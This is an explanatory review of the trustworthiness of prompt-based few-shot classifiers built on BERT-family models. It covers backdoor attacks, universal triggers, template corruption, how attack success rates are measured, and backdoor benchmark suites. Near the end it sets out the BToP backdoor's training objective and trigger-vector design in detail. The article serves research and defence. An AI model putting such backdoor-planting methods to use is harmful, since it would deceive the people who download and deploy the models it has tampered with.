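# Trustworthiness of prompt-based few-shot learning in pre-trained language models

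## Turning a language model into a classifier with a few examples

Prompt-based few-shot learning builds a text classifier from a pre-trained language model and a handful of labelled examples. A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text before it is adapted to a particular task. A text classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or spam and legitimate email. Building one usually takes thousands of labelled examples. The prompt-based method needs far fewer because it rewrites the task as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, which is the kind of task the model was trained on.

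Researchers developed the method mainly in 2020 and 2021, mostly on BERT and related models, which have up to a few hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network). Most doubts about the resulting classifier's trustworthiness arise because its behaviour comes mostly from a network that somebody else trained, and because its owner may have only 32 labelled examples to check it with.

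### One film review, step by step

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books using masked language modelling. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random, and the network predicts each of them from the text on both sides. For each one, it outputs a probability for every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000. Training then raises the probability of the original token, so nobody has to label the text. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special blank symbol, and either replaces the others with random tokens or leaves them unchanged. Devlin and colleagues didn't blank every chosen token because they expected the symbol never to appear once users adapted the model to a task, but prompt-based learning does use it at that stage.

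To classify the review "The last half hour alone is worth the ticket." as positive or negative, the user first wraps it in a template, a piece of text that contains a blank, and gets "The last half hour alone is worth the ticket. It was ____." The model then computes a probability for every vocabulary entry in that blank. Suppose it assigns 0.12 to "great", 0.03 to "terrible" and the remaining 0.85 to other words, such as "good" and "fun". A verbalizer maps words to class labels, in this case "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The classifier ignores all other words and divides each of the two probabilities by their sum, 0.15, which gives 0.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative. It therefore outputs "positive" and reports a confidence of 0.8.

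That division removes the absolute size of the two probabilities, so 0.0012 and 0.0003 would also have given 0.8 and 0.2. The resulting confidence is conditional on the blank holding one of the two chosen words, and it doesn't measure how well either word fits the sentence.

A verbalizer can also list several words per class. If V(y) is the set of label words for class y, and T(x) is the input x inside its template, the score of the class is the total probability of its words:

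p(y | x) = Σ p(blank = v | T(x)), summed over every word v in V(y)

*Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) both use this form. Adding "good" (probability 0.09) to the positive words and "bad" (0.01) to the negative ones gives sums of 0.21 and 0.04, which renormalise to 0.84 and 0.16. Renormalising changes the confidence in the winning class but never which class wins. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) includes this step from the start by applying the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, to the scores of the label words alone. With one word per class, the result is identical to the division above.

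So far the model has learned nothing from labelled data. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains it on labelled examples. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the review above, the loss is about 0.22 if the correct label is positive and about 1.61 if it is negative. The larger loss leads to a larger adjustment.

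### Why the old exercise helps when examples are few

Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new layer, the classification head, instead of having the model fill in a blank. The head takes as input the vector of numbers that the network computes for a special marker at the start of the text, and it has one row of weights per class. These weights start at random values. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, the head has 2,048 weights (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020, *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*), and 32 examples are not many for training them. The prompt-based method adds no new weights, because the network already has a trained output for every word in its vocabulary.

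Gao and colleagues also fixed the experimental setting that most later papers copied. They gave the model K = 16 labelled examples per class and a development set (used for choosing settings) of the same small size, and repeated each experiment on five random draws of the data. The small development set matters. Tuning on thousands of held-out examples, as some earlier work did, brings back the labelled data that the few-shot setting is supposed to lack. Their results with hand-written templates show where the method pays:

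| Task | Template, no training | Ordinary fine-tuning, K = 16 | Prompt-based fine-tuning, K = 16 | Ordinary fine-tuning, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 49.5 | 48.4 | 77.2 | 92.6 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 2.0 | 33.9 | 9.3 | 62.6 |

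The figures are accuracy in percent, except for CoLA, where they are a correlation coefficient times 100. On film reviews, the model with a template and no fine-tuning already beats ordinary fine-tuning on 32 examples, so the examples only have to improve predictions that are already fairly good. On question types, the template gives no such advantage, and ordinary fine-tuning with a new head does better. For CoLA, Gao and colleagues suggest that ungrammatical sentences differ too much from the model's training text. The method suits tasks with short inputs, few classes and a natural one-word answer, and much of the work on its security uses benchmarks of this kind.

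Schick and Schütze use restaurant remarks to illustrate how two labelled examples can leave a task ambiguous. One remark praises a pizza, and the other, with a different label, says that better sushi costs half as much. A third, unlabelled remark says that the pizza was average and not worth the price. Its label is unclear because the labels might separate pizza from sushi, or remarks about price from other remarks. A description of the task can resolve this ambiguity, and a template with meaningful label words provides one in compressed form.

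Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many training examples that description is worth. They trained RoBERTa-large with a head and with a prompt on growing amounts of data, 1,892 runs in all, and estimated how many extra examples the head needed to reach the same accuracy. The head needed about 3,500 more on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, and about 280 more on the much smaller RTE. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted model was the one that needed more, by about 420 examples. They then replaced the label words with random first names. The prompt's advantage over the head fell from 90 examples to 12 on CB, a task with 250 examples, but barely changed on MNLI. Apparently, the model can learn to use arbitrary label words if it has enough data, and needs meaningful ones only when data are scarce.

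Gao and colleagues tested how the choice of label words affects accuracy on film reviews, using 16 examples per class. Accuracy was 92.7% with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, and still 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative. Swapping the two animals lowered accuracy by another five points, which they could not explain, and swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered it to 83.2%. Pre-training leaves associations in the model that the user did not choose and might never think to test.

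### What stays fixed and what training changes

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of the field, sorts prompt-based methods by what the template consists of and which parameters training can change.

Schick and Schütze's pattern-exploiting training (PET) uses discrete prompts, which are templates made of ordinary words. Because nobody can tell in advance which template will work, the user writes several, fine-tunes a separate model for each, and uses the models together to label a large set of unlabelled text. The user then trains an ordinary classifier with a head on those labels. On a dataset of news articles with four topics, PET reached 87.5% accuracy with ten labelled articles in total, while ordinary training stayed at chance (25%). With 1,000 labelled articles, the two methods tied. Some later papers use the name "PET" for a version that keeps the group of models but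 drops the unlabelled text.

LM-BFF, Gao and colleagues' method, needs no unlabelled text. It uses a second language model to propose templates and keeps those that perform best on a small development set. During training, it can also add one labelled example per class alongside each input.

Continuous prompts replace the template's words with trainable vectors. This is possible because a language model converts every word into a vector before processing it, and it can also process vectors that don't correspond to any word. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed one such method, P-tuning, in *GPT Understands, Too*, because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change accuracy. When they asked an unmodified BERT which country a place is in, adding the word "In" before the blank raised accuracy from 31% to 51%. P-tuning learns the vectors through training, so nobody has to search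 for a good wording. DART, by Zhang and colleagues, also replaces the label words with trainable vectors, using unused vocabulary entries. With K = 16, it scored 93.5% on film reviews, against 92.3% for LM-BFF and 92.2% for P-tuning, but these gaps are not much larger than the variation between draws of the data. Its lead was clearer where no single word names the class, as in labelling the relation between two entities. With eight examples per class, DART scored 51.8 on one such dataset, LM-BFF 43.2 and ordinary fine-tuning 26.3.

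For classification, P-tuning updates the vectors and the model together. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze the model and trained only the vectors, called a soft prompt. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers per task. Soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a model of that size but fell short on smaller ones. These experiments used full training sets, so they do not establish that soft prompts work with 16 examples.

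Two other techniques leave the original weights unchanged. Adapters are small trainable modules placed between the layers of a frozen network. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) reports that adapters came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on a standard benchmark while adding 3.6% more parameters per task. Low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021), expresses the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and trains only those. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 change requires training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

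| Method | Template | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | All weights, plus a new head |
| PET, LM-BFF | Words | All weights |
| P-tuning (classification) | Vectors | The vectors and all weights |
| DART | Vectors, also for label words | The vectors; papers differ on whether the model's weights change too |
| Soft prompt tuning | Vectors | The vectors only |
| Adapters, LoRA | Optional | Small added modules |
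| In-context learning | Words and solved examples | Nothing |

Freezing the weights matters for trust as well as cost, because the user then deploys exactly the weights they downloaded.

In-context learning, the last row, is easy to confuse with the other methods because it also starts from a prompt and a few examples. It puts the solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt and changes no weights. The technique became famous with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, and small models gain little from it. When Gao and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large 32 demonstrations and no training, accuracy on film reviews rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, while the score for spotting duplicate questions fell from 49.7 to 36.1. LM-BFF also puts demonstrations in the prompt, but it trains the weights, so it belongs with fine-tuning. The difference determines where an attacker can interfere, since in-context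 learning exposes the demonstrations themselves to tampering.

### Where small adapted models are still in use

Large chat models can now classify text from an instruction alone, but businesses with a lot of text still train BERT-family models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of this kind with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The small models were competitive and often better, with cost and delay lower by a factor of ten to a hundred. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Walmart that sorted survey answers into 16 topics with a RoBERTa-based model and passed an answer to GPT-3.5 only when the small model's confidence was below 0.5. The combination reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 97.5%, at 4.4%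 of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone.

The Walmart classifier was trained on 21,000 labelled answers, and the datasets of Valdes Gonzalez each supply between 25,000 and 560,000 training examples, so neither result is few-shot. Their large models are also not current. The results do show that small adapted classifiers are still used in production.

Few-shot use is narrower. *ALPET* (2025) applies PET to finding Wikipedia sentences that need a citation in languages with little labelled data, the situation PET was designed for. The fill-in-the-blank approach has also been applied to newer models. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) trains ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on a broad collection of instructions. The model then classifies using its original word-predicting output, in some cases with no task examples.

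Researchers still study soft prompts, as in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) reports that adapters are widely used. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are publicly available. The older security results are probably most widely relevant today to people who download these modules, because they rely on a stranger's training much as people who download a whole model do.

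### What "trustworthiness" covers

*COVER* (2023), a paper on an attack against templates, opens with an early statement of concern about trustworthiness. Tan, Chen and colleagues wrote that prompt-based learning works well when data are scarce, but that "the trustworthiness of PLMs [pre-trained language models] is of paramount significance" and flaws in templates can mislead these models. Their experiment is narrower than the term suggests, since it only damages the wording of templates for models tuned on eight examples. Across the literature, trustworthiness covers four properties that need separate tests.

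Resistance to manipulation concerns an adversary, who might plant a hidden rule in the model or craft an input that produces the wrong label. Robustness concerns inputs that differ from the training examples without anyone intending harm, such as reviews of kitchen appliances given to a classifier trained on film reviews. Many papers use "robustness" for both, but Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, had good reason to distinguish them. Earlier studies had found prompt-based models more robust than fully fine-tuned ones under natural shifts, but Nookala and colleagues found that on deliberately altered inputs, the plain version of prompt-based learning lost more of its accuracy than full fine-tuning did.

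Stability is how little the classifier changes when someone draws a different set of sixteen examples, restarts training from another random seed or rewords the template. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the standard deviation of accuracy across five draws was 0.9 points on film reviews and 5.1 on question types, so a single reported accuracy can overstate or understate a method's performance.

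A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all the reviews it labels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should have the right label. The Walmart arrangement depends on calibration because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 never reaches the larger model. Valdes Gonzalez lists access to probabilities as an advantage of small models because it lets an owner correct them afterwards, although the correction requires labelled data.

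With only a few examples, all of this is harder to check. Le Scao and Rush warned that a prompted model may repeat the biases of its pre-training, above all in the few-shot case, where the method "mostly relies on the pretrained model". The same dependence would carry over a defect that somebody deliberately put in the pretrained model. Accuracy, stability and good calibration are no evidence about manipulation, since a classifier with a hidden rule can have all three on every ordinary input its owner tries.

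## Kinds of attack and how their success is counted

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. It makes the model misbehave when a trigger appears, which can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a template. The model then usually gives one fixed answer, called the target label, such as "not spam".

Three other attacks mislead a model without altering it. A universal trigger is a phrase, found by search, that misleads a clean model on many inputs. A per-input adversarial example is an input that the attacker has edited until the model gets it wrong, and the same edit may not work on other inputs. Template corruption changes the template but not the input.

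A formula helps to keep the four apart. A prompt-based classifier computes

label = V(f(T(x); θ))

where x is the input, T the template, f the network with weights θ, and V the verbalizer. A backdoor replaces θ with other weights, which give the usual label for x but the target label once the trigger is in x. The other three attacks leave θ alone. A universal trigger adds the same words to every x, an adversarial example makes a different change to each x, and template corruption replaces T.

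### What the attacker controls

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who publishes a tampered language model without knowing what its users will do with it. *NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption for an attack that links triggers to likely label words inside the network. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* assumes a stronger attacker, who has the full training set for the user's task (about 6,900 film reviews in one case), while the user has 16 examples per class. This is a deliberately hard test for a defence, but it doesn't show what an attacker who knows nothing about the task could achieve.

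In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who runs a training service. A user uploads a few labelled examples, and the service returns a trained continuous-prompt model containing a backdoor, with trigger words chosen for each input. The service starts from a clean pre-trained model, so checking where that model came from does not protect the user.

An attacker may also control only the training examples, for instance by publishing a dataset. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such an attacker knows neither the model nor the training procedure, and that users can inspect the data. A user with 32 examples can read them all, so crude poisoning is more likely to be noticed than in a dataset of 100,000. Clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps its correct label, is harder to spot by reading.

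A backdoor attacker usually needs access twice, during training and again when the model is in use, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input. The second access is unnecessary if the trigger is the template or something that ordinary users write anyway. In the scenario of Mei and colleagues, the attacker sends test messages to the finished classifier, works out which trigger leads to which label, and then inserts the right one. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing*, therefore slightly oversimplify when they say that a backdoor attacker controls training but not the model's later use, while an adversarial attacker controls use but not training.

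| What the attacker controls | Attack | What the attacker need not touch | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | Backdoor | The user's examples and template | Xu and colleagues; Mei and colleagues |
| A training service | Backdoor | The original pre-trained model | Cai and colleagues |
| Training examples | Backdoor | The model and the training procedure | Cui and colleagues |
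| The template | Template corruption | Weights and inputs | Tan and colleagues |
| Test inputs, with one phrase for all | Universal trigger | Weights, examples and template | Xu and colleagues |
| Test inputs, with a new edit for each | Per-input adversarial example | Weights, examples and template | Nookala and colleagues |

### Where the definitions strain

Xu and colleagues searched an untampered RoBERTa for universal triggers, and many of the phrases they found resembled leftover web page text, such as button labels and scraps of page code. Part of the model's training text came from the web and still contained some markup, from which the model had apparently learned false associations. These phrases count as universal triggers rather than backdoor triggers because a search found them and nobody had planted them.

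Now suppose somebody had scattered the same debris across the web on purpose. Researchers have already shown that web-crawled training data can be poisoned, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The resulting weights could be identical, but the phrase would now be a backdoor trigger. The definition depends on the model's history, which somebody who has only the weights cannot see.

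Detectors built for TrojAI often flagged plain classification errors as backdoors. Adversarial examples made detection even harder, since a clean model that fails on a small patch of an image behaves much like a tampered one. The organisers therefore made their test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that the planted rules would stand out. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that a model learns by itself "natural trojans", such as always associating cows with grass, and warn that attackers can potentially exploit them just like planted ones.

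The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 had the same problem with large language models. Contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the planted triggers that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was much easier to find some text that produced the outputs than to find the planted text. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, a measure of how much of the planted triggers they recovered. This was no better than a simple method that sampled similar sentences at random.

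A trigger's origin matters to users mainly when they choose a remedy. Downloading the model again from a trusted source removes a planted rule, but not a false association that the trusted model learned by accident.

A change to a template can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Suppose a company rewords "It was ____" to match its house style, and accuracy falls by ten points. An attacker could have made the same change, so only intent separates template corruption from an unlucky edit, but the two should be measured differently. A deployer picks a wording for ordinary reasons, so the average drop in accuracy over sensible rewordings is a fair estimate of the risk. Attacks should be measured by the largest drop, because an attacker looks for the worst wording.

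A deployer's edit can also weaken an attack by chance. Mei and colleagues found that Xu and colleagues' backdoor worked less often when the user's template was found by automatic search than when it was written by a person. An attacker who can edit the template inside a company's own software could probably do something simpler, such as swapping the label words, so template corruption is a separate threat mainly where people copy templates from strangers.

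### What counts as a success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. In a backdoor attack, it shows how well the backdoor is concealed when compared with the accuracy of an untampered model. On RTE, the small entailment dataset, Mei and colleagues measured 71.8% for the tampered model and 72.3% for the untampered one. A user who downloads the tampered model has no untampered version to compare it with, and even with one, a few dozen examples could not reveal a half-point gap.

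Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack works. For backdoors, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definition, which is how often the model predicts the target label when the trigger is present. This definition doesn't specify which inputs to include. If the target label is "positive", predicting it for a review that was already positive isn't evidence that the trigger worked. *BITE* (2022), a paper on another backdoor attack, therefore leaves out test inputs already in the target class. Mei and colleagues define the rate over all poisoned inputs. Xu and colleagues start from the inputs that the model classifies correctly, and count a success if any trigger in a set changes the prediction.

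The differences are large. Take 200 film reviews, half of them positive, with "positive" as the target label and a single trigger. Three classifiers would score as follows:

| Classifier | Target label, over all inputs | Target label, over negative reviews only | Correct predictions that the trigger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate in both classes; the trigger does nothing | 50% | 10% | 0% |
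| Always answers "positive" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% accurate in both classes; the trigger always yields "positive" | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A useless trigger scores 50% by the first rule, because the model labels 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones "positive". A perfect backdoor scores only 50% by the last rule, because it cannot flip reviews that the model already correctly labels "positive". Xu and colleagues still reported an average of 99.5% for their backdoors, because they planted six triggers, designed to lead to different labels, and needed only one of them to work on each input.

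Readers can sometimes infer from the published numbers which rule a paper used. Mei and colleagues also inserted their trigger into the inputs of an untampered model that was 90.1% accurate on film reviews, and got a success rate of 11.2%. If they had included the positive reviews, the figure would have been near 50%, so they probably attacked only reviews outside the target class.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on large language models, seems to have included every class when counting successes. In its tests on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the BadNets attack had a success rate of 51.5% on film reviews (two classes), 27.4% on news articles (four classes) and 7.9% on encyclopaedia entries (14 classes). These rates are close to the one half, one quarter and one fourteenth that a trigger with no effect would score on balanced data, so the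 51.5% does not show that the attack works half the time.

### The classifier that ignores its input

The classifier in the second row of the table ignores its input, which makes it a useful check on any way of scoring attacks. It has 50% clean accuracy and, under either of the two target-label rules, 100% attack success. Cai and colleagues add accuracy and success to measure "overall performance", which gives this classifier 150 out of 200.

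BadPrompt scores 189.1 on the SST-2 film reviews (92.0 for accuracy plus 97.1 for success), much better than a classifier that ignores its input. But one reduced version, tested on a second set of film reviews, scored 154.0, barely more than such a classifier. Two rival attacks in the same comparison, EP and LWS, had the highest success rates of the five, but their accuracy stayed around 50% on the four two-class tasks and 20% on the six-class one. They had apparently ruined the classifier, which its owner would notice at once. Liu and colleagues report a similar case in ELBA-Bench, where an attack on a text-message classifier has a success rate of exactly 100% and an accuracy of exactly 50%.

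The sum also gives accuracy and success equal weight, although they don't matter equally to an attacker. Raising success from 87% to 97% changes little, but a ten-point drop in accuracy might lead the owner to discard the model. It would be fairer to set a limit on how much an attack may reduce accuracy, then compare success among the attacks that stay within it.

Cai and colleagues define success as the share of correctly predicted inputs that the trigger causes the model to misclassify, which is the last column of the table. Taken literally, this definition would give the constant classifier a score of 0, and no backdoor with a single target label could score much above 50% on a balanced two-class task. Their 97.1% must therefore come from a different calculation, probably one that counts target-label predictions.

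### Several tries at the same input

Suppose each trigger flips the model's prediction on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. An attacker who needs only one trigger to work succeeds on 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of inputs with three triggers and 46.9% with six, even though each trigger is no more effective on its own.

Xu and colleagues also counted this way for universal triggers, with three phrases per attack, and ran the same test on sets of three random phrases. On film reviews, sets of random five-word phrases succeeded 33.0% of the time. If the three phrases worked independently, each would flip about 12.5% of the inputs. They probably don't, because a review that is hard for the model to classify is likely to be flipped by more than one phrase. Depending on the overlap, the average phrase could flip anywhere from 11% to 33%. Averaged over all six tasks, the random sets reached 17.7%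 and the best kind of searched set 49.9%, so the search added about 32 points to what three random phrases achieved.

Whether to count the best of three depends on whether the attacker can see the result of each attempt. Someone posting to a forum whose filter accepts or rejects each message immediately can try again. An attacker with only one chance must choose a trigger in advance, so the average over single triggers is the relevant number. Cui and colleagues used this average when they tested two backdoored models that others had released. They note that the creators of one model got different results because they had reported only the best-performing triggers. Even Cui and colleagues' test gives the attacker a slight advantage, because they fed each trigger to the finished classifier and treated whatever label it produced as the trigger's target.

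### Success without an attack

Mei and colleagues found that even models without a backdoor often gave the target label for triggered inputs on RTE. BERT did so for 47.3% of these inputs, and DistilBERT, a smaller model, for 50.4%. The BERT model was only 72.3% accurate, and its mistakes were apparently skewed towards the target label.

The backdoor raised the success rate to 100% on both RTE and film reviews. The untampered model's rate was already 47.3% on RTE, compared with 11.2% on film reviews, so the backdoor added only 52.7 points on RTE, the smallest gain of the six tasks, and 88.8 on film reviews. Few-shot classifiers tend to make more mistakes than fully trained ones, so they are especially likely to show a high success rate even without a backdoor.

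Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between two success rates. They train one model on poisoned data and one on clean data, give both the same triggered inputs, and subtract the clean model's success rate from the poisoned model's. For BERT on film reviews, a backdoor triggered by inserted words succeeds 100% of the time on the poisoned model and 8.9% on the clean one, a difference of 91.1 percentage points. For an attack that rewrites each review in the style of poetry, the rates are 93.4% and 79.5%, a difference of 13.9 points. On a hate-speech dataset, the poetry attack's rates are 90.0% and 88.6%, a difference of 1.4 points.

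They give two reasons. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which they found for 21.1% of the poetry-style reviews. It can also change what a review means, in which case the supposedly wrong label is correct.

Cui and colleagues found a much lower baseline for a style attack on the same film-review dataset. When they removed every poisoned example before training BERT, the rewritten reviews still received the target label 29.0% of the time, compared with the 79% to 85% that Shen and colleagues report for their clean models. It isn't clear why the two results differ, and until that is explained, neither baseline is safe to reuse in a new experiment.

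Subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's also limits how large the result can be. On RTE the clean model's rate was already 47.3%, so even a perfect backdoor could not have produced a difference above 52.7 points. Reporting both rates avoids this problem, as does counting only the inputs that a clean model still classifies correctly with the trigger in place.

### Benchmark suites

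Benchmark suites should make results comparable by running many attacks under the same rules. Four suites cover backdoors in text, but they don't all measure the same thing:

| Suite | What it contains | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBackdoor | 12 attacks and 5 defences | Left to future work |
| TrojAI | Clean and tampered models on which to test detectors | Not among the text tasks listed below |
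| BackdoorLLM | 8 attacks, 12 datasets, 7 large language models | Poisoned reasoning examples in the prompt |
| ELBA-Bench | 12 attacks, 18 datasets, 12 large language models | Poisoned demonstrations in the prompt |

OpenBackdoor, a toolkit by Cui and colleagues, mainly contributes separate testing rules for attackers who release a dataset, a pre-trained model or a model already fine-tuned for a task. For a released dataset, the tester has to vary the share of poisoned examples. For a pre-trained model, the tester has to fine-tune it on clean data for several different tasks. The last rule matters because success can vary widely between tasks. One released model, NeuBA, had a success rate of 73.4% on film reviews and 2.1% on news topics. The malicious training service of Cai and colleagues doesn't fit any of the three situations exactly, because it returns a fine-tuned model but also has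 the user's own examples.

OpenBackdoor also checks whether triggered text still reads naturally, using grammar errors and perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model), and whether it keeps its meaning, using an automatic similarity score. Some successful attacks score poorly on similarity. Cui and colleagues planted six backdoors using short film reviews and then fine-tuned each model on a large clean set of longer ones. An attack called TrojanLM still succeeded 92.7% of the time, but its triggered texts scored only 7.1 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Such an attack would be of little use to someone trying to get a particular message past a filter, because adding the trigger would change what the message says.

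TrojAI, which began in 2020, tested backdoor detectors. Its organisers trained models with and without backdoors, withheld some from contestants, and published scores on a leaderboard. From 2022 the programme also covered removing backdoors. The text tasks were sentiment classification, finding names and answering questions from a passage, and the programme later included large language models.

Benchmarks of this kind can be unintentionally easier than the real problem. In one TrojAI round on large language models, the tampered models had learned their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they completed a phrase after seeing its first word, which revealed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers then switched to backdoors that changed the content of an answer, for example by adding an advertisement for an invented product.

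The other two suites cover large language models. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) describes itself as the first comprehensive benchmark of backdoor attacks on these models. ELBA-Bench is larger, with more than 1,300 experiments, and separates attacks that train small added modules such as LoRA from attacks that only change the prompt. Its coverage of defences is limited, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The models it tests, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

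ELBA-Bench also reports a useful measure called the false trigger rate, which is how often the model gives the target label for text that resembles the real trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor. On a dataset of Twitter posts, an attack called CBA had a success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 99%, while another, GBTL, had rates of 88.3% and 8.8%. Because CBA's backdoor responds to almost any text similar to the trigger, ordinary users may activate it by accident, a weakness that its success rate doesn't show.

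Neither OpenBackdoor nor ELBA-Bench tests prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples. Papers on this kind of fine-tuning have used the experimental setting of Gao and colleagues. Cai and colleagues and *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* both use RoBERTa-large, the DART method and the same five datasets, so their accuracy figures are roughly comparable. Xu and colleagues use the same model but mostly different datasets, and they give the classifier 64 examples per class on the two hardest tasks.

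## Backdoors planted in the model before it is adapted

Anyone can upload a language model to a public repository, and the people who download it seldom know how its maker trained it. Xu and colleagues argued in 2022 that prompt-based learning makes this especially risky. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. An attacker can release a model that works normally until a trigger appears.
2. Prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model very little.
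3. The hidden rule therefore survives in every classifier that users build on the model.

Even a small change to the model during adaptation could damage the backdoor's rule. A rule that survives is still useless to the attacker unless it leads to one of the user's class labels, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. Xu and colleagues designed their attack, BToP ("Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning"), so that the attacker doesn't need to know the labels.

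### From trigger to vector

Before RoBERTa-large predicts the word in a blank, it computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for that position. The BToP attacker chooses six rare tokens as triggers, t₁ to t₆, and an arbitrary target vector for each, v₁ to v₆. The attacker then continues the model's pre-training with the loss

L = L_words + (1/6) Σ ‖F(x, tᵢ) − vᵢ‖

summed over the six triggers and averaged over the training sentences x. F(x, tᵢ) is the vector that the model computes at a blank in x when the sentence contains tᵢ, and the bars stand for distance. L_words is the usual penalty for wrong guesses at masked words, and it keeps the model normal on text without a trigger. Xu and colleagues needed only one pass over 30,000 unlabelled sentences from Wikipedia.

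The target vectors become associated with classes only after the attacker releases the model, when a user picks label words, such as "good" and "bad", and trains the classifier. A given trigger always produces roughly the same vector at the blank, and the classifier derives its answer from that vector, so the trigger always leads to the same answer, whatever the review says.

The attacker can't control which answer that will be, so the attack uses six vectors in three opposite pairs. Suppose, for simplicity, that a label word's score is the inner product of its own vector with the vector at the blank. If g and b are the vectors of "good" and "bad", "good" scores higher when the vector at the blank is v and (g − b) · v is positive. With −v the sign reverses and "bad" scores higher, so each pair covers both classes. RoBERTa's real output layer is more complicated, so opposite vectors will probably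 let the attacker reach both classes, but this isn't certain.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on fake reviews, fake news, hate speech, news topics and two sets of film reviews. They trained each classifier on 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. Each task had four templates, which placed either a bare blank or a short hand-written phrase before or after the text. Averaged over the templates, the attack's success rate ranged from 98.1% to 100% across tasks, with a mean of 99.5%. The rate barely changed when they used 128 examples per class. On fake reviews, the tampered model was 83.8% accurate, compared with 85.9% for the untampered one.

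These rates count an attack as successful if any one of the six triggers works on an input, so an attacker who could force only two of the four news topics would still get a perfect score. The experiment is good evidence that the planted vectors survive few-shot training, but weaker evidence that an attacker can obtain a particular label.

### How far few-shot training moves the model

Xu and colleagues described the claim that prompt-based fine-tuning changes little as an intuition. They supported it with a plot in which, after training, the vectors for text with and without a trigger still formed separate groups. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a related claim more directly. They asked whether a straight-line approximation around the pre-trained weights θ₀ can describe the fine-tuned model:

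f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The approximation works if the weights move so little that these rates stay almost constant. Training then mostly recombines features that the model already had.

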